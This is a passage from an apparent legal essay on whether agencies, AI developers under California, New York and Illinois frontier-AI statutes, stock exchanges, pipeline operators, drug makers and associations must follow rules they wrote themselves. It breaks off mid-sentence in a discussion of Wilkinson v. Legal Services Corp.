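Under the Energy Department's rules, the public had forty-five days to point out technical errors in a finished energy-efficiency standard, and the department then had thirty days to publish it. The Obama administration completed several standards in December 2016. After President Trump took office in 2017, the department held them back, saying it was still reviewing them. An environmental group sued, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the department had to publish them. It did so in January 2020.

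People who sue over a missed deadline can use three legal routes:

- The APA allows a court to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld, if the action is discrete and legally required.
- The Mandamus and Venue Act of 1962 allows a court to order a federal official to perform a clear duty owed to the person suing.
- Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, contain a citizen-suit provision that lets members of the public sue an agency for failing to perform a duty that is not discretionary.

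A plaintiff can lose by suing under the wrong statute. A waste company sued the Navy under the APA to enforce a law that had its own citizen-suit provision. The company could not use that provision because it had not given the required sixty days' notice, and the Ninth Circuit held that it could not use the APA instead.

These statutes let someone bring a case, but the court must still decide whether the agency must meet a deadline it set for itself. Most courts say it must, citing the Accardi doctrine. Mastrodimos thinks this stretches the Supreme Court's decisions, which mostly protected individuals in disputes with an agency. An agency could also cite *American Farm Lines* and argue that a timetable for its own work is a housekeeping rule. Mastrodimos suggests courts could justify enforcing these deadlines on the principle that an agency may not exempt itself from its own law, but leaves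 open whether enforcement is desirable overall.

A minority of courts have refused. In 1994 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began hearings on a proposal to restrict smoking at work. Its regulations gave it 120 days after a hearing to issue a rule, decide that none was needed, or announce that it would issue one later. The hearings ended in March 1995, and the agency took none of these steps. An anti-smoking group asked the D.C. Circuit to order it to act. The court refused in 1996, concluding that the agency had meant the deadlines only as goals. It had already held that the deadlines Congress set for the agency were not mandatory, and thought it would be odd to treat self-imposed ones more strictly.

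That reasoning may not apply elsewhere. The Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits hold that judges must enforce a deadline set by Congress, while the D.C. Circuit also considers the agency's competing priorities. In 2018, a federal court in Washington state held the immigration service to its own thirty-day limit for deciding work permit applications. An applicant waiting for a permit also has a more direct interest in the deadline than a group waiting for a general rule.

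Even a successful suit may bring slow results. The EPA should have issued its federal plan for landfill emissions by November 2017, but it did not publish the final version until May 2021, after several states had won an order against it. Judges can hold officials in contempt for disobeying such an order, but they rarely do.

Mastrodimos also points out that when courts made the Trump administration complete work that the Obama administration had scheduled, they partly overrode a change of policy that voters had chosen. The new administration could have repealed the deadlines, but a deadline may pass before its repeal is complete.

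### Evidence obtained in breach of a manual

A criminal defendant may want the court to exclude evidence that investigators obtained by breaking their agency's rules. The Supreme Court refused to exclude such evidence in *United States v. Caceres* (1979). Alfredo Caceres was accused of bribing Yee, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent who was auditing his 1971 tax return. Yee secretly recorded three meetings in early 1975, at which Caceres paid him two instalments of $500 and offered another $2,000 for help with later returns.

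The IRS manual required agents to get the Justice Department's approval before recording such a meeting, unless there was an emergency with less than 48 hours to get it. Approval came in time for only the third meeting. The IRS had treated the first two as emergencies, but the lower courts found that any urgency came from "government-created scheduling problems", so they excluded those two recordings.

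The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that courts must enforce a regulation when the Constitution or a statute requires the agency to follow it. Neither required outside approval here, because an agent may lawfully record his own conversation with a suspect. Stevens also found no due process violation, since Caceres had not relied on the manual when he offered the bribes. Stevens acknowledged that courts often set aside agency decisions under the APA when an agency breaks its own rules, but Caceres was instead asking the Court to keep evidence from a jury.

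Stevens also worried that if courts excluded evidence after every breach, agencies would write fewer rules to restrain investigators, or word them as mere recommendations. He did not suggest that the IRS would abandon its recording rules if it lost this case. But he thought it better to have protective rules and tolerate an occasional honest mistake. In this case, the officials had tried in good faith to comply, and the Justice Department would probably have approved the recordings if they had asked in time.

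Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented. He argued that in the earlier cases the Court had protected people from breaches of agency rules even when no statute or constitutional provision required the rules, and without asking whether anyone had relied on them. He also thought the decision would "inevitably erode respect for law" among the officials who enforce it.

Marshall was right that the majority's test fits the earlier cases badly. No statute required the Attorney General to give Accardi the Board's independent judgment, and Vitarelli did not have to show that he had relied on the security regulations. The fear of discouraging agencies from writing rules would apply to those cases too. The better way to distinguish the cases is by how much the remedy burdens the government. Accardi could have had a new hearing and still lost, whereas excluding the recordings might have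 prevented the government from proving a crime.

### Why money is rarely available

A person harmed because an agency broke its rule usually cannot claim damages. The federal government is immune from suit unless Congress consents, and in the APA Congress consented only to claims "seeking relief other than money damages". A court applying the APA can cancel a decision or order an agency to act, but it cannot award compensation for harm suffered before it ruled.

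The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for injuries caused by federal employees' negligence. The injured person must show that a private individual would be liable under state law for similar conduct, and breaking a federal procedure is seldom enough by itself. The Act also excludes claims about officials' discretionary decisions, but an agency's own rule can help overcome that exclusion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that federal officials had licensed it without test data that their regulations required, and had approved the batch for release against agency policy. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because an official has no discretion to ignore a rule that specifically prescribes what to do.

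Another exception is the Back Pay Act, which generally entitles federal employees to lost pay when a court or other authority corrects an unlawful dismissal. Courts can also sometimes order an agency to pay a benefit that a statute already requires, because this enforces an existing entitlement rather than compensating for an injury. The farmers in *Lyng* could not easily have used this argument, since they had missed the deadline to apply.

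## The statutes that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks

A private company can normally drop an internal policy whenever it likes, as long as it has not broken a contract or misled anyone. But California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and California and New York expressly require them to comply with it.

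AI developers invented safety frameworks themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. When New York legislated, its lawmakers described frameworks as an established industry practice but found that not every developer gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

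*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims. This is meant to produce evidence about a fast-moving technology before legislators commit to detailed rules.

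### California's sequence of duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of fifty people or cause $1 billion in damage.

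Since January 1, 2026, California has required a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The verbs overlap, but each adds a requirement. A developer might implement its framework by setting up a testing process for all its models, but fail to comply with it by skipping the process for one model because a release is running late. The Accardi doctrine addresses this kind of breach when an agency commits it.

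The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
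- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight

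The legislature chose the ten subjects a framework must cover but left nearly all the content to the developer. The section does not set thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A cautious developer and a careless one could both cover all ten, and each would then have to comply with what it had written.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

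The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps taken to fulfil the framework. The developer may include this in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

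These reports let outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct for each model. But the developer writes both the framework and the reports, and it may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception applies only to "this subdivision", which contains only the ban on false statements, and the duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision. Suppose a framework promises a certain test before every release, and a manager reasonably but wrongly believes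 that a colleague has run it. If the company announces that it followed its framework, the exception may protect the announcement, but it does not excuse the failure to run the test.

### New York's amended law

New York first took a different approach. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026.

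The amendment removed the ban on unreasonable risk and replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's. New York will therefore hold developers to standards they write themselves rather than to the one its legislature had written. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as codified, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The bill amending New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same verbs as California's law, "write, implement, comply with", and covers the same ten subjects. It has the same good-faith exception, which applies only to statements. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase missing from California's version. The enforcement clause also makes it a separate violation when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI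 framework", which comes close to writing the Accardi doctrine into a statute for private companies.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can issue regulations and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself.

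The requirement of detail could be important, because developers can easily comply with a vague framework. Metzger and Stack saw the same problem with agency manuals. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how detailed the frameworks are, will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, sees the three laws as intentionally coordinated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the other two laws' definitions, thresholds and structure.

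LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill that the legislature passed as requiring large developers to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework. The summary does not include the words "comply with", but the bill itself may. Even without those words, a developer would find it hard to meet a duty to implement a framework while ignoring it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois also prohibits misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

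The act's main new requirement is an annual audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislature included annual audits in SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but left them out of SB 53.

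Accardi lost in 1955 because the government held nearly all the evidence. A state attorney general who suspects that a developer skipped a test will also depend heavily on the company's records. An auditor with access to those records could find the breach before the attorney general does, if the audit covers the company's conduct as well as its written policies.

### The prospect of federal law

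Congress could override all three laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

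LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a federal bill, GAAIA, that would impose transparency duties similar to those in California and New York and add independent audits. Such a law might keep developers' duty to follow their own frameworks as a federal requirement, while a law that only blocked state laws would end it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, but thinks the results could bring a federal standard.

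States may also go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development.

### A duty that the legislature created

The Supreme Court imposed the duty in *Accardi*, and lawyers still disagree about its source. Developers cannot exploit that disagreement, because state legislatures wrote their duty to comply into the statutes. A court has to decide what the developer promised, what it did, and whether the difference amounts to a failure to comply, but not whether the framework has the force of law.

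This makes the duty clearer but also easier to remove, since a state legislature can repeal it and Congress can pre-empt it. While it stands, a developer has less room than an agency to avoid the duty by staying silent. The worry in *Caceres* about discouraging agencies from writing rules applies only in part, because the statute requires a large developer's framework to cover all ten subjects, though the developer can promise less about each.

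The statutes also differ from *Accardi* in whom they protect. Accardi challenged his own deportation and Service his own dismissal, but a safety framework protects the public in general, for example through a promise to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

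That would be a serious obstacle if courts tested frameworks the way they test agency manuals, since a developer could say that its testing schedule protects no particular individual. Under SB 53 this argument should fail, because the legislature has already required the developer to comply, regardless of who benefits.

*Sierra Club v. Leavitt* is a closer parallel than *Accardi*, since the EPA's deadline for pollution controls also protected the public at large. An environmental group brought that case, but New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. The public will have to rely mainly on state attorneys general, who may have other priorities.

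### Private rules that bind only their author

In *Paul v. FAA*, the constitutional problem was the danger that an airline would exercise government power over somebody else. A law that penalizes an AI developer for violating a safety framework it wrote seems different, because the developer's rules apply to itself.

A developer's framework binds only that developer. Anthropic's promises do not restrict OpenAI, and Anthropic can change them if they prove too strict. Companies cannot refuse the duty to have a framework and comply with it, but that duty comes from elected legislators. Public officials also control enforcement, since the attorney general decides whether to sue and a judge decides whether the company broke its framework.

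A framework can affect outsiders, such as customers who lose access to a model the developer thinks is too dangerous to offer them. But a company could restrict its customers in the same way without any statute. The constitutional concern would be much greater if a state punished one developer for falling short of another's framework. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates industry best practices, but not to adopt a competitor's rules.

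Illinois comes closer to the problem because a private auditor will judge another company's conduct. If an unfavourable audit automatically led to a penalty or stopped a release, the developer could complain, as Paul did, that a private body had decided its legal position. But Wilson Sonsini notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, so an auditor's conclusion would be evidence of a violation, and the company could still dispute it in court.

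### Changing first and explaining later

An agency must usually give notice and reasons before it changes a regulation. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without inviting comments or getting the state's approval, and it has up to 30 days afterward to explain the change. New York has the same rule.

The change-in-position doctrine has no counterpart in these statutes, which set no standard for the justification a developer must give when it changes its framework. A developer could apparently satisfy SB 53 by writing that competitors had released similar models without the safeguard it was abandoning. The ban on misleading statements would require that explanation to be honest, but it would not have to be persuasive.

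A developer can therefore rewrite an inconvenient commitment the day before a release. SB 53 provides weaker protection than the *Accardi* doctrine, because the Attorney General in *Accardi* could not have replaced his regulations overnight without anyone noticing. The law does stop a company from indefinitely keeping a promise on its website while ignoring it, and it forces the company to disclose material changes publicly.

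The 30-day allowance also creates a gap, because the statute does not specify which version of its framework a developer must follow before it publishes a change. Suppose a developer drops a test on March 1, releases a model on March 10 without running the test, and publishes the new framework on March 30. On March 10, the public could see only the version that required the test.

The developer could argue that the allowance makes sense only if a change takes effect before publication. The attorney general could reply that the statute requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a private revision is no defence. The attorney general's reading seems better suited to a transparency law. Otherwise a company accused of a breach could claim that it had revised its framework shortly beforehand, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

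Disputes may also arise over which changes are material, a term section 22757.12 does not define. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, it amended a footnote about the security standard for its more capable models. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but someone worried about espionage at AI companies could reasonably have called it material.

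There is a good argument for letting developers move quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute paper comparing the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A developer that discovers a new danger may also need to tighten its framework at once, and a year of public consultation would then do harm.

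That argument is weaker when a developer wants to relax a safeguard. A legislature could let developers tighten their frameworks immediately but require notice before they loosen them. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that it would be difficult to decide which changes loosen a framework.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and was a comprehensive rewrite. By July 8, the company had revised it four more times, faster than any federal agency could revise a regulation.

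The main change concerned what Anthropic would do if its competitors took fewer precautions. Its earlier policy committed it to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still argues for the more demanding recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

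Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

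The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review these reports. It must also publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps with plans for improving its safeguards, but it describes the goals in them as public and "not hard commitments". That gives them much the same status as the land use plans in the *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* case. If a developer used this language in the framework it publishes under SB 53, a state would struggle to prove that missing a goal was a failure to comply.

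Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite defends the change as the right way to reduce risk and argues that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The same person acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally if necessary, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

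GovAI takes a position between these. It thinks honesty about a company's constraints is better than promises the company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Under the Accardi doctrine, Anthropic did not break its rule by replacing it. The critics' complaint is closer to the change-in-position doctrine, because they had relied on the old policy. If that policy had been a federal regulation, critics could have objected before the change took effect, and a court could have asked whether a problem that had not yet arisen was a good enough reason for the change. Anthropic might still have won under the lenient test in *Fox*. SB 53 would have required only a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published its reasoning with the new version.

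An earlier episode comes closer to a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the delay had produced better evaluations and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. No statute required Anthropic to follow its policy at the time. If a developer broke a similar commitment in an SB 53 framework today, the reasoning in *Arizona Grocery* would suggest that a longer interval should apply only to future evaluations and not excuse the late one.

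SB 53 may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses "catastrophic risk" in a general sense, not as any statute defines it. Where a law such as SB 53 sets specific thresholds, Anthropic handles the requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". It would then have a statutory duty to follow those frameworks, but not its better-known policy. A misleading statement in the policy could still be unlawful, because California's ban covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

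## Private bodies already required to follow their own rules

Federal law required securities exchanges, pipeline operators and drug manufacturers to follow rules they wrote themselves long before California and New York imposed similar duties on private bodies. State courts impose a milder version on private associations. None of these duties depends on the Accardi doctrine, but in one unusual case a federal court considered whether the doctrine applied to a corporation that Congress had created and declared to be private.

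### Stock exchanges

American stock exchanges are usually private companies that perform a public function. They write the rules for trading on their markets and discipline brokers who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets. Lawyers call such bodies self-regulatory organisations. Another is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms.

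Section 19(g)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every self-regulatory organisation to comply with the Act, the SEC's regulations and "its own rules". The organisation must also enforce those rules against its members, "absent reasonable justification or excuse". This exception applies only to the duty to enforce, so it could excuse an exchange for failing to catch a dishonest broker but not for breaking its own rules.

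An exchange can break its own rules by accident. Under the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.34, the main trading session begins with an opening auction, which matches waiting orders to set a starting price for each security. On January 24, 2023, the exchange skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities.

As the SEC explained in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), the trouble began the night before, after staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off. An automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff blamed the failure on unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed without asking a supervisor.

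Overnight, the backup published quotes with a price of zero for the 2,824 securities. The exchange's software treated any published quote as a sign that the day's auction had already happened. Staff noticed before 2 a.m. that both systems were running. They shut down the backup, restarted the primary, and thought they had solved the problem. But the primary system received the false information again when it reconnected to the market data.

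At 9:30 the exchange went straight to continuous trading. Prices swung so sharply that automatic safeguards paused trading in 84 securities, and 81 fell by at least 10 per cent. More than 4,000 trades were eventually cancelled because of the disruption. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were working normally, but its staff did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09.

The SEC found that the exchange had broken Rule 7.34, and therefore section 19(g)(1), by skipping the auctions. It also found that the exchange had broken an SEC regulation on trading systems, because it had no written procedure for checking whether the auctions had taken place. On March 6, 2026, the exchange settled by agreeing to a $9 million penalty and an order against future violations, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC set a single penalty for both violations, so it is unknown how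 much was for breaking Rule 7.34. The exchange had separately paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed for trading losses. Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026) quotes a statement that the exchange had "promptly compensated affected market participants".

This case resembles the earlier example of an AI company that mistakenly announces it has run a safety test. The exchange's staff assumed the auctions had taken place, and the SEC did not treat the 9:48 announcement as a separate violation. But the staff's mistaken belief did not excuse the failure to hold the auctions. In deciding to accept the settlement, the SEC considered the exchange's prompt repairs, which included requiring a second person's approval to override a failed check.

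### Exchanges without a rule

An exchange must file its rules and any changes with the SEC, so it cannot avoid its duty to follow its own rules by leaving a practice out of them. In 2014, the SEC accused the New York Stock Exchange and affiliated exchanges of running parts of their business with no effective rule in place and of breaking rules they did have. The exchanges agreed to hire an independent consultant and, together with an affiliated broker, to pay $4.5 million. The SEC's enforcement director warned that the agency would act against exchanges that operated without rules as well as those that broke them.

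During unusual volatility on August 24, 2015, NYSE Arca, another exchange in the group, limited how far prices could move in the auctions that restart trading after a pause. Its rules provided for such limits in opening and closing auctions but not in these. In 2018 the SEC found that Arca had violated both the filing requirement, because it had no rule for the limits, and section 19(g)(1), because it had not followed its existing rules for reopening auctions. According to Monitor Daily's *NYSE to Pay $14 Million Penalty for Multiple Violations*, the limits slowed the market's efforts to clear a backlog of unmatched orders. The $14 million settlement also covered other failures, including a mistaken trading halt.

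The Chicago Board Options Exchange paid a $6 million penalty after the SEC accused it of failing to police its members properly, in a case that involved rules against abusive short selling. It was the first financial penalty against an exchange over its regulatory work rather than its business operations. The SEC described an inherent conflict between an exchange's duty to regulate and its commercial interests. Mastrodimos worried about a similar conflict when an agency applies a rule to itself.

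The exchanges settled all four cases, so no court had to decide whether the SEC had read section 19(g)(1) correctly or whether an exchange had a defence. The settlements are good evidence of how the SEC uses the section, but weaker evidence of how a judge would apply it in a contested case.

### Investors who sue an exchange

Investors have a much harder time than the SEC holding an exchange to its rules. The Act does not expressly let them sue over losses caused by a breach, and federal appeals courts have refused to infer that right. In *Spicer v. Chicago Board Options Exchange* (1992), for example, the Seventh Circuit rejected a suit that options investors brought under a related section of the Act after the 1987 market crash.

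Exchanges and FINRA also have absolute immunity from damages claims over their regulatory work. Courts reason that they are doing a job the government would otherwise have to do. In 2007 the Second Circuit held that this immunity protected the New York Stock Exchange from claims that it had failed to supervise the firms that managed trading on its floor. But in *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets* (2017), the same court refused immunity to exchanges accused of giving high-frequency traders an unfair advantage by selling them special data feeds and faster connections. The court thought the exchanges were acting as businesses, not regulators, when they sold these services.

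A skipped auction is hard to place on either side of that line. Running an auction is part of the service an exchange sells, but deciding whether to halt trading when something goes wrong is a regulatory function. In litigation over Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's 2012 share sale, a federal trial judge in New York drew a similar line, letting some claims about the design and testing of Nasdaq's software proceed but holding Nasdaq immune for its decision not to halt trading.

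A clause in the SEC's 2026 settlement covers possible private suits. If investors win damages over the missing auctions, the exchange may not ask a court to reduce those damages on the ground that it has already paid the $9 million penalty. The clause gives investors no new right to sue.

### Pipeline manuals

Pipeline operators must also follow rules they write themselves, although they regulate nobody else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural manual for operations, maintenance, and emergencies* requires an operator of an oil or other hazardous-liquid pipeline to "prepare and follow" a manual of written procedures for each pipeline system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) imposes the same duty on gas pipeline operators, who must review and update their manuals regularly. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation,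 enforces both rules.

PHMSA can impose civil penalties. In January 2026 it proposed a $9.6 million penalty, its largest ever in a pipeline safety case, for alleged violations of the safety regulations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Record Fine Against Pipeline Operator* (2026). The figure indicates only how large a penalty an operator may face, not the usual penalty for ignoring a manual.

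An operator accused of ignoring its manual has an obvious defence if the manual was stricter than the regulations. Suppose the regulations require an inspection once a year, the manual calls for one every six months, and the operator inspects once a year. The operator could say that it met every government requirement and that PHMSA should not punish it for failing to do more.

The wording of the regulations makes it difficult to argue that an operator is free to ignore its own procedures when they are stricter than the regulations. PHMSA's *Operations & Maintenance Enforcement Guidance* (2017) reproduces a rule that forbids running a hazardous-liquid pipeline at a lower level of safety than that required by the regulations "and the procedures" the operator must establish. Those words would add little if an operator's procedures could never require more than the regulations. The operator's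 best reply is that the rule covers only procedures it is "required to establish", and nobody required it to promise a second inspection. But the regulations require it to follow the manual, and they do not divide the manual into compulsory and optional parts.

PHMSA further supported this reading in an April 2026 notice about Appendix C, nonbinding guidance that some operators copy into their manuals. It said that an operator must follow its written manual, but that adopting part of Appendix C "does not make any other portion of that document enforceable". This implies that the adopted part is enforceable, even though the operator was free to leave it out. An operator may also adapt the guidance as long as its plan still meets the minimum requirements.

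That is the agency's position, not a court ruling, but it addresses much of the worry about discouraging good rules. An operator that borrows one useful idea does not take on the rest of the document. It can also drop a voluntary promise by changing the manual before departing from the promise, much as the Attorney General could have freed himself from his regulations by amending them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that put a voluntary test in the framework it must follow under SB 53 could not excuse skipping the test by pointing out that the statute had never required it.

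PHMSA can also act when an operator follows a bad manual. Under the procedure reproduced by CustomsMobile, a regional director who considers a manual inadequate sends the operator a notice that identifies the problem and proposes a revision. The operator has 30 days to comment, offer its own revised procedures or ask for a hearing. If a senior official then finds the manual inadequate, PHMSA orders the operator to amend it.

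### Drug production procedures

Drug manufacturers must follow a similar rule, 21 CFR 211.100. A manufacturer must have written production procedures designed to ensure that each drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity it is supposed to have. Staff must follow these procedures, document each step as they perform it, and record and justify any deviation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rule mainly through inspections. If inspectors find serious problems, the agency may send the company a warning letter and ask for a response within 15 working days. The letter is not a penalty, but the FDA can then ask a court to order the drugs seized or production stopped, and the Justice Department can prosecute.

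Under the federal drug statute, a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer did not follow good manufacturing practice in making it, even if the finished product would pass every test. The FDA therefore does not have to prove that anything was wrong with a particular pill. Congress chose this approach because testing a sample cannot guarantee the quality of a whole batch. A manufacturer that ignored its procedures cannot defend itself by showing that no patient was harmed. The engineer in *Lopez*, by contrast, had to show that the FAA's breach had harmed him.

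The rule is more flexible than section 19(g)(1) because it lets staff deviate from a procedure if they record and justify the deviation. No written procedure can cover every fault in a machine, so staff will occasionally need to do this. A company that skips a step and records its reasons at the time is in a much better position than one that looks for reasons after an inspector arrives.

### Private associations

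Courts make clubs, professional bodies and trade associations follow their own rules, since there is usually no regulator to do it. Courts do this mainly because an association's constitution and bylaws work much like a contract with its members. A member who joins and pays dues on those terms can object if the association expels him by a procedure the bylaws do not allow.

Judges are nevertheless reluctant to intervene in the affairs of private organisations. *California Dental Association v. American Dental Association* (1979) concerned a dispute between a state dental association and its national parent over the discipline of a dentist. The California Supreme Court held that even when an association has plainly broken its bylaws, a court should consider how much the injured party needs protection, and then how far a ruling would intrude on the association's independence and burden the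 courts, before it intervenes.

An association can defend itself by arguing that a dispute is an internal matter that it understands better than a judge does. The argument is strongest when the bylaws use terms that call for professional judgment, such as ethical conduct. It is weaker when they require a simple procedure, such as a vote or a hearing, because a judge can tell without special expertise whether it took place.

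This body of law offers little help to someone who wants to hold an AI company to its safety framework. The balancing test protects people the association owes something under its own rules, usually its members. A member of the public who worries about a model's dangers has not joined the company or agreed to any bylaws. If the company argued that courts should respect its independence, a state attorney general suing under SB 53 could answer that the legislature has already decided that compliance is not an internal matter.

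### The inspector general's performance reviews

The Legal Services Corporation is a nonprofit that Congress created in 1974 to fund civil legal aid for people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 1989 it hired David Wilkinson, a former Attorney General of Utah, as its first inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to Congress. He and the corporation soon quarrelled over how much he should audit, how he could hire staff and whether he could have his own letterhead. In February 1991 the board decided not to renew his two-year contract.

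Wilkinson sued. The corporation's personnel manual provided for a performance review after 90 days, another every year, and an improvement plan for anyone whose work fell short, but he had received none of these. He relied on the Due Process Clause and the Accardi doctrine, where an ordinary employee might have claimed breach of contract. The corporation replied that neither applied, because Congress had declared by statute that it was not a federal agency or any other arm of the government.

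In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.*, Judge Joyce Hens Green first held that the corporation was part of the government for constitutional purposes, so the Constitution applied to it. In 1995 the Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, the national passenger railway, even though Congress had called it private. The case for treating the Legal Services Corporation the same way was at least as strong, because the corporation had a public purpose, nearly all its money came from Congress, and the President appointed every member of its board.

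Green also had to decide whether the corporation's rules could count as law, because she had concluded that a person who sues under the Accardi doctrine must identify the specific law that officials broke. She held that they could, because Congress had given the corporation general power to make rules and had not expressly excluded its personnel policies. Without that power, she wrote, a government-created corporation's personnel policies would be "no more public 'law' than those of any other private employer", and its employees would have to sue for breach of contract instead.

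Wilkinson still lost, for three reasons:

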